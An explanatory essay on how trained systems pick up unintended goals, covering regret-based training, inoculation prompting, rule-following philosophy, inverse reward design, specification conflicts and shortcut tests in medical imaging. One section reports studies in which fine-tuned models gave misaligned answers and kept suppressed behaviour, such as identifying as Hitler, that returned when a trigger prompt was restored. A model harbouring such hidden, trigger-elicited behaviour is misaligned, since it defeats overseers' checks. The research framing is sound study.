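The researchers had decided beforehand that the instruction was relevant and the viewpoint wasn't, which is hard to dispute for a robot that takes instructions. But a factory might give each workstation a fixed job and want its robots to work out the job from where they are standing. It would need demonstrations that teach the robots to rely on the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

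Designers may also not know which cue will mislead the system. The minimax-regret method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues can help because it searches for levels where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. They also prove that in ordinary training, a few conflict levels, which separate the true goal from a proxy, may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are conflict levels. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere falls at most α short of the best average return, so training that accepts any agent within ε of that best can accept this one whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if α is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, an agent could fail every conflict level and still be accepted.

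Minimax-regret training evaluates the agent on the mix of levels where it does worst, so rare failures count as much as common ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent is within ε of optimal by this standard, its return is also within ε of the best possible on any mix of the same levels.

Their experiments fell short of the ideal. One version of the method could only replay levels it had already encountered, so it had trouble when conflict levels were very rare. Another version edited levels, and it prevented misgeneralization even when the original supply contained no conflict levels, if the edits could create them. But in a more complex game with keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from experience. It treated the highest return so far on a level as the best possible return, but agents rarely got high returns by chance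 on levels with few chests.

In the warehouse, even a perfect search could generate a dock door without a marking, but it couldn't calculate the regret of a robot that drove past it unless the company had said whether the robot should stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

### Telling a pretrained model what to learn

A new employee who watched the robot for a morning would probably guess that the doors matter, because people know what loading bays are for. A large language model has also learned a lot about human purposes from its training text, and designers can tell it what they want. Training that starts from such a model may therefore be more likely to produce some of the possible goals than others. This is a good reply to the formal results, which concern what feedback or data can establish without further information.

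Experiments with a technique called inoculation prompting show that a single sentence can affect which of two traits a model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers but added an instruction to every example. Finally, they tested the models on unrelated prompts without the instruction:

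| Instruction during training | Language in the test | Capitals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English | often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | almost never |

The model doesn't keep the trait it was instructed to show. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. If the prompt already tells the model to answer in Spanish, training doesn't have to change its general behavior much to produce Spanish answers. But the prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model learns to use them everywhere.

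The effect depends on what the model already knows. The researchers first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that another called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice." had a weaker effect.

Inoculation prompting conveys an intention indirectly, since the designers name the trait that they *don't* want the model to keep. They have to know that the data contain two traits and which one they want. The method also separated the traits imperfectly, because the instruction meant to keep GPT-4.1 from learning to respond in Spanish also made it learn the wanted trait, writing in capital letters, less reliably.

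A pretrained model's expectations can also mislead it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unusual but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it began to give some misaligned answers to other questions. They suggest that the model had in effect treated the strange answers as a sign of bad intent, though nobody had chosen them to teach malice. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the problem, presumably because it accounted for the apparent malice.

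Later work suggests that inoculation often hides a trait instead of removing it. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers inoculated models against identifying as Hitler, using a training prompt that told them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Without a system prompt, none of the models identified as Hitler. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the rate was 90%, and close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produces.

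The inoculation prompt can itself become a misleading cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that marks the unwanted behaviour with an invented word. Prompts that negated the training instruction often still triggered that behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between seeds. The models had apparently learned to respond to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence.

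Designers can also describe what they want directly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of principles, then tested them on clauses that later training hadn't demonstrated, with inconsistent results. Replacing the documents' examples of models following those clauses with general descriptions of the same length made the documents less helpful.

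A statement of intent can therefore provide information that the training data lack, but designers still need to check what the model learned from it. The warehouse company could tell a pretrained robot to stop at every dock door, marked or unmarked, and then send it past an unmarked door to see whether it stops. Whoever writes that instruction has to know whether the company wants the robot to stop at unmarked doors.

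## What if the designer never decided?

The company may not know whether it wants the robot to stop at unmarked doors. Every door in the first warehouse had a marking, so nobody had to decide. When someone finally asks what the company intended, "intended" could refer to any of four things:

- the written specification;
- what the designers had in mind when they wrote it;
- what the designers would say on reflection, once they knew the relevant facts;
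- what the people who use the robot need.

Suppose the engineers wrote "Stop at every bay marked in yellow" while picturing the dock doors where pallets leave, and mentioned the paint only because it was easy to describe. The second warehouse has an unmarked door where staff load lorries every morning and which they keep shut in the afternoon. A robot parked there would block the busy walkway next to it. If the engineers knew this, they would want the robot to wait before the walkway and call an operator.

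| What "intended" refers to | What the robot should do at the unmarked door |
|---|---|
| The written specification | drive on |
| What the designers had in mind | stop |
| What they would say on reflection | wait before the walkway and call an operator |
| What the staff need | stop in the morning, drive on in the afternoon |

Shah and colleagues' distinction between the design objective and the ideal objective roughly covers the first two rows. The verdicts in the other two rows can change after the robot is finished, because the engineers may learn something or the staff may change their schedule.

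### Is there always a fact to find?

It is natural to think that the designers' thoughts settle the matter wherever the specification doesn't. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument against this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, "quus":

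x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If they want to go on using the word as before, they should answer 5.

The sceptic's suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to name a fact about the person that refutes it. Their past answers fit both functions. If they memorised a general instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. The sceptic also rejects appeals to mental images, distinctive feelings and the greater simplicity of addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the problem isn't one of memory, since the sceptic grants the person perfect recall of everything they did and thought and still concludes that there was never a fact to remember. Kripke presents the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it struck him, and doesn't endorse it himself.

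The engineers have used the phrase "loading bay" only for places with both a door and a marking, so their past use fits several rules. More training data of the same kind couldn't rule any of them out, and Kripke's argument extends the problem to the engineers' own thoughts. Their case is more realistic than his, because sensible engineers could disagree about whether an unmarked door counts as a loading bay, whereas nobody seriously thinks that "plus" means quus.

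One of the main replies appeals to dispositions, or how someone would respond if asked. On this view, the person meant addition because they were disposed to answer with the sum, and the engineers meant doors if they would have said "stop" when shown an unmarked one. An advantage of this view is that the company can check what the engineers meant by asking them.

The reply has two well-known difficulties. First, people have no disposition to add numbers too large for them to handle, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, how someone would answer isn't the same as how they should answer, since people make mistakes in arithmetic without changing what they mean by "plus".

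The second difficulty is more serious in the warehouse. An engineer might say "stop" when shown a photograph of the door and "drive on" when shown a floor plan with the walkway. Anyone can check a sum, but the only way to check the engineer's answer may be to ask the engineer to think again, and the new answer could depend on which picture came first. If so, asking the question creates an intention the engineer didn't have before.

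Kripke's Wittgenstein turns to the community instead. We may say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours in enough cases. This gives a condition for when we are entitled to talk about meaning, but not the fact the sceptic asked for. It also helps little where a community has no settled practice, as at the company, where nobody has dealt with an unmarked door before. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* combines the two replies by explaining meaning through agreement in people's dispositions or, if there is only one speaker, through the stability of that speaker's dispositions. It gives up the idea of criteria for correct use.

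The company can use this idea without settling the philosophical question. If ten engineers separately look at the door and the floor plan, all say "stop", and say the same a week later, insisting that they never decided would be pedantic. If they split six to four, or keep changing their minds, there is probably no existing intention to discover, and someone has to decide.

### Gaps in contracts

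Economists and legal scholars regard undecided cases as normal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, which is routinely impossible. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because the parties presumably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

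Some gaps are oversights, and others exist because writing down every case would take too much work. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect that they, or a court, will know more later. So the company might have had a good reason not to decide about unmarked doors until it had seen a warehouse with some.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person hired on the same terms walks around it. Their contract doesn't mention vases, but law and custom fill the gap with implied terms, and the person knows that others would blame them for breaking the vase or make them pay for it.

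The authors conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need systems that can draw on outside norms in this way, by predicting which actions a community would condemn. They don't think designers could build in a list of norms, because norms depend so much on context. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, but unacceptable if those patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery.

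General norms would settle some of the warehouse robot's cases. Nobody should have to write down that it mustn't block a fire exit. But no general norm determines whether an unpainted door is a loading bay. A new forklift driver would ask a colleague, which works only if the warehouse has a practice for such doors.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot could at least detect that its instructions leave a case open. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer chose that reward with the training setting in mind, so it is good evidence for that setting but may be poor evidence for others.

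Let w be the written reward and w* the true one. The method assumes that

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the behaviour that w produces in training is according to w*. A higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the engineers wrote a reward for stopping at doors, and the robot starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of three readings: doors, markings, or only places with both. In the first warehouse, a robot following the written reward stops at every bay and nowhere else. That is perfect behaviour under all three readings, so the probabilities stay at 1/3. A person would probably take the word "door" as some evidence that the engineers cared about doors. The method ignores this because it assumes that designers choose a reward only for the behaviour it produces in training.

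The robot then chooses the plan with the best worst case across the plausible rewards. If a correct stop scores 1, a wrong stop scores −1 and driving on scores 0, the worst case for stopping at an unmarked door is −1, so the robot drives on. It also drives past markings without doors, and stops only where it finds both. But if driving past a real bay also scores −1, stopping and driving on have the same worst case wherever the robot finds only one of the two, and the rule favors neither.

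Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simple grid world, where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding grass and lava. The designer's training map contained no lava. In one version, two sensors identified the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot preferred targets on which both sensors agreed, and entered the lava less often. All the methods had more trouble when the designer had based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

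The cautious robot avoids pleasant surprises as well as lava. It would stay away from a giant pot of gold if the training map had none, so the researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. They also assume that a true reward exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes this reward as something the designer knows implicitly. If the engineers never decided about unmarked doors, they have no implicit knowledge of the answer for the robot to infer. The robot's uncertainty is still useful because it identifies a case that somebody needs to decide.

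### Do longer specifications help?

Developers of chat models write much longer specifications than a line about yellow bays. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that such documents leave open. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote user requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats.

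The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and used the larger as the measure of disagreement. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

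Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. The researchers therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five answers failed in 0.7% of the cases where the OpenAI models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all seem to violate the specification, it may not allow any clearly acceptable answer.

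The judges also disagreed often. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers counted an objection from any single judge, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%, so the result depends heavily on who interprets the document.

In one of these disputes, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the model replied that it had no access to any bank's method but could give a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answer acceptable, but OpenAI's o3 objected that it didn't say the model was not a licensed financial professional. Such a disclaimer can look like boilerplate that a model has merely learned to attach to financial words, but it is part of a correct answer if the specification requires it. The two judges had the same specification and disagreed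 about whether it required the disclaimer.

In another dispute, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model wrote one with no false statements. The judges disagreed about whether leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. The specification required accuracy but didn't settle whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy.

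Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to cause conflict, so 9.7% is not an estimate of how often a specification fails in ordinary use. The judges can also make mistakes, although the researchers checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules. The study is good evidence that a long document still leaves many cases open, and that comparing several models finds them efficiently.

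### Asking about the cases that matter

Once designers know that a case is open, they can ask someone to decide it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for finding the most useful questions to ask. Now suppose that in the cows and camels example, every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. The method makes a network learn two rules, one based on the animal and one on the background, then asks a person to label a photograph for which the rules give different labels, such as a cow in the desert.

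The network has two or more outputs, called heads, which share most of its layers. Each head must classify the training photographs correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled photographs from the new setting, and training pushes their predictions on these towards statistical independence. In simplified form, it minimises

the heads' errors on the training data + λ × the mutual information between their predictions on the new data.

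Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing wouldn't work as well, because one head could learn to use the same cue as the other and give the opposite answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land during training. They measured worst-group accuracy, which here is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ensemble of two networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8%, and the new method scored 82.4%. With only four labels from the new setting, the new method also did better than two rival methods that used 128. On a benchmark of celebrity photographs where the misleading correlation was weaker, however, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while an established method reached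 81.1% when the researchers could tune it for that measure.

For the warehouse robot, two photographs would be enough to choose among the three readings: one of an unmarked door and one of a marking without a door. If the company says "stop" at the unmarked door, the robot should follow doors. If it says "drive on" there, the robot should follow markings if the company says "stop" at the marking, and require both if it says "drive on" again. The robot needs unlabelled images from a place where doors and markings occur separately, such as the second warehouse.

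Nearly everyone already agrees on the label for a cow in the desert. But whoever labels an unmarked door, perhaps a contractor who has never seen the warehouse, may be deciding on the spot what the label should be. The method would treat the two labels alike. Lee and colleagues also describe an alternative, where a person looks at which part of an image each head uses and picks the head that uses the right one. The person then judges the cue directly, so their choice may reveal more about their reasons than a label does.

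### Pointing at what matters

People who teach a robot by demonstration can also show it which objects matter. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues describe a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands next to the cup, the robot may learn to reach beside the bowl. The researchers let teachers attach small printed cubes to the relevant objects and describe aloud what they are doing. Software then blacks out everything else in the training images. A second network learns to extract the same information from complete images, so the robot needs neither the cubes nor the spoken descriptions after training.

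Ten people tried this with a task in which the robot had to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with the cubes and speech, and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone. They managed about nine demonstrations with the extra steps and eleven without. Robots taught with the cubes and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for those taught by demonstration alone, although they were trained on fewer demonstrations. Eight of the ten people had used robots before, so complete beginners might find the method harder.

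The same laboratory's earlier method used electronic beacons. In *RECON*, Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues taught a robot to put toast on a plate and ignore a bowl. Attaching a beacon took 2.3 seconds on average, while a demonstration took 16.6. With four demonstrations and beacon data, the robot learned to follow the plate, but without the beacon data it confused the plate with the bowl.

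The researchers also simulated teachers who made mistakes. Beacons on less relevant objects still helped somewhat, but beacons on randomly chosen objects gave worse results than no beacons. Stating carelessly what matters can therefore do more harm than not stating it.

Both methods assume the teacher knows what matters. Dai and colleagues point out that some users may want a robot to rely on colour or the background, which would make standard techniques for ignoring such things counterproductive. Their method leaves the choice to the teacher. But an engineer who hasn't decided between doors and floor markings might attach a cube to each. The software would then keep both in the images, and the robot would still have no guidance for cases where it found only one.

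### When people disagree

These methods find out what one person wants, or get that person to decide. They can't settle a dispute between people who have already made up their minds. Suppose the engineers, the safety manager and the warehouse staff rank the three readings as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | doors | markings | both |
| Safety manager | markings | both | doors |
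| Warehouse staff | both | doors | markings |

If each has one vote, doors beat markings by two to one, markings beat "both" by two to one, and "both" beats doors by two to one. Whichever reading the company chooses, a majority would prefer another, and asking everyone again would only confirm their rankings.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work in economics showing that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own interests. People also have to make collective judgements about which values to pursue, and those judgements will conflict with somebody's values. Even a system that perfectly follows the company's decision will therefore be misaligned with the people who opposed that decision.

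Contracts deal with this partly by giving someone the authority to decide whatever the text leaves open. In the economic models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, the parties produce the most value together if control goes to the one whose unwritten decisions have the greater effect on that value. That might favour the second warehouse's manager over the engineers, since the manager decides how the staff use the doors. The models don't show that the outcome is fair to a forklift driver who has to work around the parked robot.

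The manager's decision determines what the robot should do from then on. Suppose the robot drove past an unmarked door on Monday, and on Tuesday the manager rules that it should stop at every door. The missed stop may have delayed a delivery, and the company now has a reason to retrain the robot. But if nobody had decided by Monday whether the robot should stop at unmarked doors, it wasn't pursuing the wrong goal that day, because the company had no goal for those doors.

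## Can a test separate proper from improper use of the same cue?

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a system can use the same cue both properly and improperly. Age is often such a cue in medical imaging. Many diseases become more common with age, so a doctor may read an unclear X-ray differently if the patient is 80. But a network that relies too heavily on age may miss one of these diseases in a patient who is 25.

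An ordinary invariance test, which changes a cue and checks that the answer stays the same, would penalise both proper and improper use of the cue. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for cases where both uses are possible. It treats age's effect on a model as the sum of a biological part, which may improve the model's predictions, and a shortcut part, which may do harm. The test varies how much information about age the model encodes and checks whether the model's fairness changes too.

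### Turning age up and down

Their main example is a network that looks for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) in chest X-rays. The test has six steps:

1. Give the network a second output that predicts the patient's age. Both outputs share most of the network's layers.
2. Scale the gradient from the age output, which is the signal that adjusts the shared layers to reduce errors about age. A positive scale makes these layers encode more about age, and a negative one makes them encode less. At zero, the network trains as if it had no age output.
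3. Train models at 25 scales, five times each with different random seeds, for 125 models in all.
4. Freeze each model's shared layers and train a new, simple predictor of age on top of them. The smaller its average error in years, the more the model encodes age.
5. Measure how much the model's rates of true and false positives change with patients' age. This is the measure of unfairness.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the error in step 4 and the unfairness in step 5.

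An ordinary model trained only to find fluid also picked up some information about age. Age predictions made using this model were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. In one, they strengthened the link between age and fluid by dropping some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. In the other, they removed the link by balancing the ages.

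| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Age link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

A larger error in predicting age means that the model encodes less about age. A negative correlation therefore means that models encoding less about age tended to be fairer, which is the pattern expected of a shortcut. The pattern was weak in the original data, strong when the researchers strengthened the link, and absent when they removed it.

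The results also show why measuring the encoding alone isn't enough. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the strengthened data.

### Race and acne

In a second experiment, the models detected enlarged hearts, and the attribute was self-reported race (Black or White). Again, models that encoded the attribute more tended to be less fair. The correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.469. It is positive here because the researchers measured encoding by how *accurately* a predictor could identify race, so a higher number meant more encoding. Some of the alternatives were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so it seemed possible to reduce the influence of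 race without losing accuracy.

The third experiment used photographs of skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the ordinary models encoded age strongly, and they were much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Despite this pattern, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unequal performance, because the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was −0.177 (p = 0.075). They suggest that, in general, performance can also be unequal because a condition looks different in some groups or because the training data contain too few examples from them.

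That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The acne correlation is nearly as strong as the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So although the test didn't find a shortcut for acne, there may still have been one.

### "As defined by the user"

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness but "does not considerably improve performance (as defined by the user)". To see why they need the second condition, suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of older and younger patients. Fluid is present in 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger. In both groups, a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with fluid and 20% of those without.

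A shadow therefore multiplies the odds of fluid by four. For an older patient, they rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. For a younger patient, they rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is only 31%. One model ignores age and flags every shadow. The other takes age into account and flags a patient only if fluid is more likely than not:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
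| Ignores age: patients with fluid found | 80% | 80% |
| Ignores age: wrong decisions | 20% | 20% |
| Uses age: patients with fluid found | 80% | 0% |
| Uses age: wrong decisions | 20% | 10% |

The second model uses age exactly as probability theory prescribes, and its overall error rate is 15% instead of 20%, but it misses every younger patient with fluid. It would fail a measure of fairness based on error rates, so its use of age can be justified only by the condition about performance. That depends on whether five percentage points counts as a considerable improvement.

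That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A clinic overwhelmed by false alarms might welcome the second model. But if missing a patient is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging younger patients with a shadow is worthwhile even at 31%. For ratios between 2.25 and about 9, the best rule that uses age makes the same decisions as the rule that ignores it. The same use of age could therefore be proper at one clinic and a shortcut at another, even with identical patients and X-rays.

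Removing all information about age wouldn't avoid this judgment. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, consider models whose internal representations have the same distribution in every group. Such a model has to flag the same share of each group. If π₀ and π₁ are the true rates of the condition in two groups and e₀ and e₁ are the model's error rates, then

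e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

In the invented clinic, the two error rates would have to add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the X-rays were. The harm from removing group information varies a lot between tasks. In one of their experiments on tabular data, where they had widened the difference between groups, removing it lowered AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and increased the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. On two chest X-ray tasks, removing it lowered AUC by only 0.01 and roughly halved the gap. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping the least group information that still allows accurate, robust and fair predictions, but someone must still decide what is accurate enough.

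Measured performance can also make an improper use look proper. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment in which 25% of the ill patients in one group were deliberately mislabelled as healthy. When a network could easily tell the groups apart, it tended to learn the false labels for that group, and its accuracy on correctly labelled data fell. If the test labels had contained the same mistakes, using group membership would have seemed to improve performance.

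Leaving the threshold to the user is a strength of the definition, because no dataset can establish how many false alarms are justified to avoid missing one patient. A definition without a user would still depend on that choice, but the formula would make it harder to see. Relying on the user does mean that two hospitals could run the same test, get the same numbers and reach opposite verdicts. A company could also call any helpful effect "considerable" to excuse a model it wanted to sell.

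A weakness of the published analysis is that it doesn't measure how much encoding age helps the models. Brown and colleagues excluded models with an AUC below 0.8, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and calculated the correlation between age encoding and unfairness among the rest. The cut-off ensures that these models are reasonably good. But if encoding age raised AUC from 0.81 to 0.90, all the models would pass, and the correlation could still suggest a shortcut. The correlation shows that unfairness depends on encoding, but to call the effect a shortcut by their own definition, a user also has to check how performance changes.

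### Chest tubes

With chest tubes, the purpose matters even more than the threshold. A tube is real evidence of a collapsed lung, but a network that relies on it can miss untreated patients.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found this problem by reviewing a network's mistakes and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no tube. In the test set, 80% of collapsed lungs had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore performed worse on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening, than on treated ones, which are usually benign.

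One remedy is to show a network where the disease is. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) tested algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. For one algorithm, people had outlined the pneumothorax in about half the positive training images. Its AUC was 0.767 for patients with a tube and 0.601 for those without. A second algorithm, trained with outlines on every positive image, had AUCs of 0.892 and 0.831. It had also trained on images from more hospitals, including the one that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not explain the whole improvement.

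Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected a network's scores without retraining it. Their training data strongly linked tubes with collapsed lungs. The resulting network separated ill patients with tubes from healthy patients without them with an AUC of 0.995. When the ill patients had no tubes and the healthy ones did, its AUC was 0.23, which is worse than guessing.

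The correction removes the difference in how common the disease is among patients with and without tubes. Suppose 75% of the training patients with tubes are ill, and 25% of those without. If an image reveals nothing except whether there is a tube, a well-calibrated network gives these two probabilities. To adjust both groups to a rate of 50%, the researchers would divide the odds by three for patients with tubes and multiply them by three for the others, so both patients would get 50%. In the experiment, a correction of this kind, fitted separately to each group, brought both AUCs to 0.73. The network had evidently learned something about collapsed lungs that the tubes had obscured. (Each test set had only 100 images, and the method needs to know which patients have a tube.)

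Whether anyone *should* make this correction depends on what the network is for:

| Clinical purpose | Role of the tube |
|---|---|
| Find untreated collapsed lungs | misleading |
| Count past cases in an archive, treated or not | useful evidence |
| Check that a tube is in the right position | the thing to look for |

For the archive, the correction would throw away good evidence. The last row is a real application. *Detection and position evaluation of chest percutaneous drainage catheter on chest radiographs* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained on X-rays to find the tip of the tube and judge its position. A network that ignored tubes would be useless for this task.

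A hospital can also include the purpose in the definition of the target. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a system meant to flag only unexpected collapsed lungs that needed prompt attention. Radiologists' reports on 97,651 studies contained 33 such cases, and the system had flagged 24 of them. A score for detecting *any* collapsed lung could have been much higher but much less useful to the hospital.

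### Approving some causal paths

Another approach is to examine how an attribute affects a decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the case of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their rate was slightly higher than men's.

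```
gender  --->  department  --->  admission
gender  --------------------->  admission
```

Kilbertus and colleagues call department a resolving variable if people accept its influence as non-discriminatory, even though gender affects it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if gender affects it along a path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. Someone who thinks the university steered women away from certain departments could refuse to treat department as resolving and so reach a different verdict from the same admissions figures.

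For fluid around the lungs, one path might run from age to heart failure to fluid, and most doctors would presumably approve it. But a network might also estimate age from the spine and raise or lower the probability of fluid accordingly. Some doctors might approve, since age is a real risk factor. Others might want the network to report only what it detects around the lungs, because they already take the patient's age into account and would otherwise count it twice.

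Removing only the unapproved influence can require giving the model *more* information. Let A be age, E an approved feature that age affects, and X another feature, which depends on both:

X = αA + βE + noise.

If a model's score is λ₁E + λ₂X, age affects it through E, which is allowed, and through the term λ₂αA, which isn't. A model that doesn't receive age can remove this term only by ignoring X. If it does receive age, it can subtract λ₂αA and keep the rest of X. For example, if X rises by 0.5 for each year of age and the model gives X a weight of 2, it should subtract 1 from the score for each year of age.

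This works only if the causal diagram is right, and data alone can't confirm that. Kilbertus and colleagues constructed two causal models that produce the same statistics for the attribute, the features, the outcome and the best prediction. The attribute affects the best prediction only through an approved feature in one model, but also has an unapproved influence in the other. They conclude that no criterion based on such statistics can determine in general whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination. Brown and colleagues' test goes beyond such statistics by changing the model, but it doesn't show which of age's effects on patients a doctor should approve.

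### A 2026 toolkit

Newer software makes it easier to find encoded attributes but leaves this judgment to its users. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combine more than 20 detection methods in one package. Most of the tests they report need only embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. If E is the embedding, A the attribute and Y the diagnosis, the package looks for

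I(E; A | Y) > 0,

which means that the embedding reveals something about the attribute even among patients with the same diagnosis.

The researchers applied 13 methods to embeddings from seven networks on one collection of chest X-rays. Between six and eight methods detected sex, and six or seven detected age and race. But three of the 13 also reported a signal every time on artificial data that contained none. Without those three, between three and five of the remaining ten detected sex, and three or four detected age and race. Simple linear predictors detected sex in most of the networks but missed race in all of them, while a clustering method detected both.

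Cajas and colleagues warn that finding an attribute in an embedding doesn't show that a model relies on it or that anyone is harmed. They also warn that what counts as a shortcut is "not entirely context-free".

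## How should a test be built and read when a cue's status is in doubt?

A tester who doesn't know whether the warehouse company wants its robot to follow doors or markings can still run a useful test. The test can measure what the robot does, but somebody at the company has to say what it should have done. One way to keep the two apart is to follow these steps:

1. Write down every plausible reading of the goal.
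2. Build conflict cases in which the readings call for different behaviour, and add some ordinary cases in which they agree.
3. Check that the system can detect each cue by itself.
4. Ask several people with a stake in the result what would be correct in each kind of case, and record their verdicts before running anything.
5. Allow "undecided" and "the system should ask" as verdicts.
6. Train the system with several random seeds if possible, since the rule it learns can depend on the seed.
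7. Run the test and report the raw counts for each kind of case.
8. Report a score under each reading.

### Finding what is open

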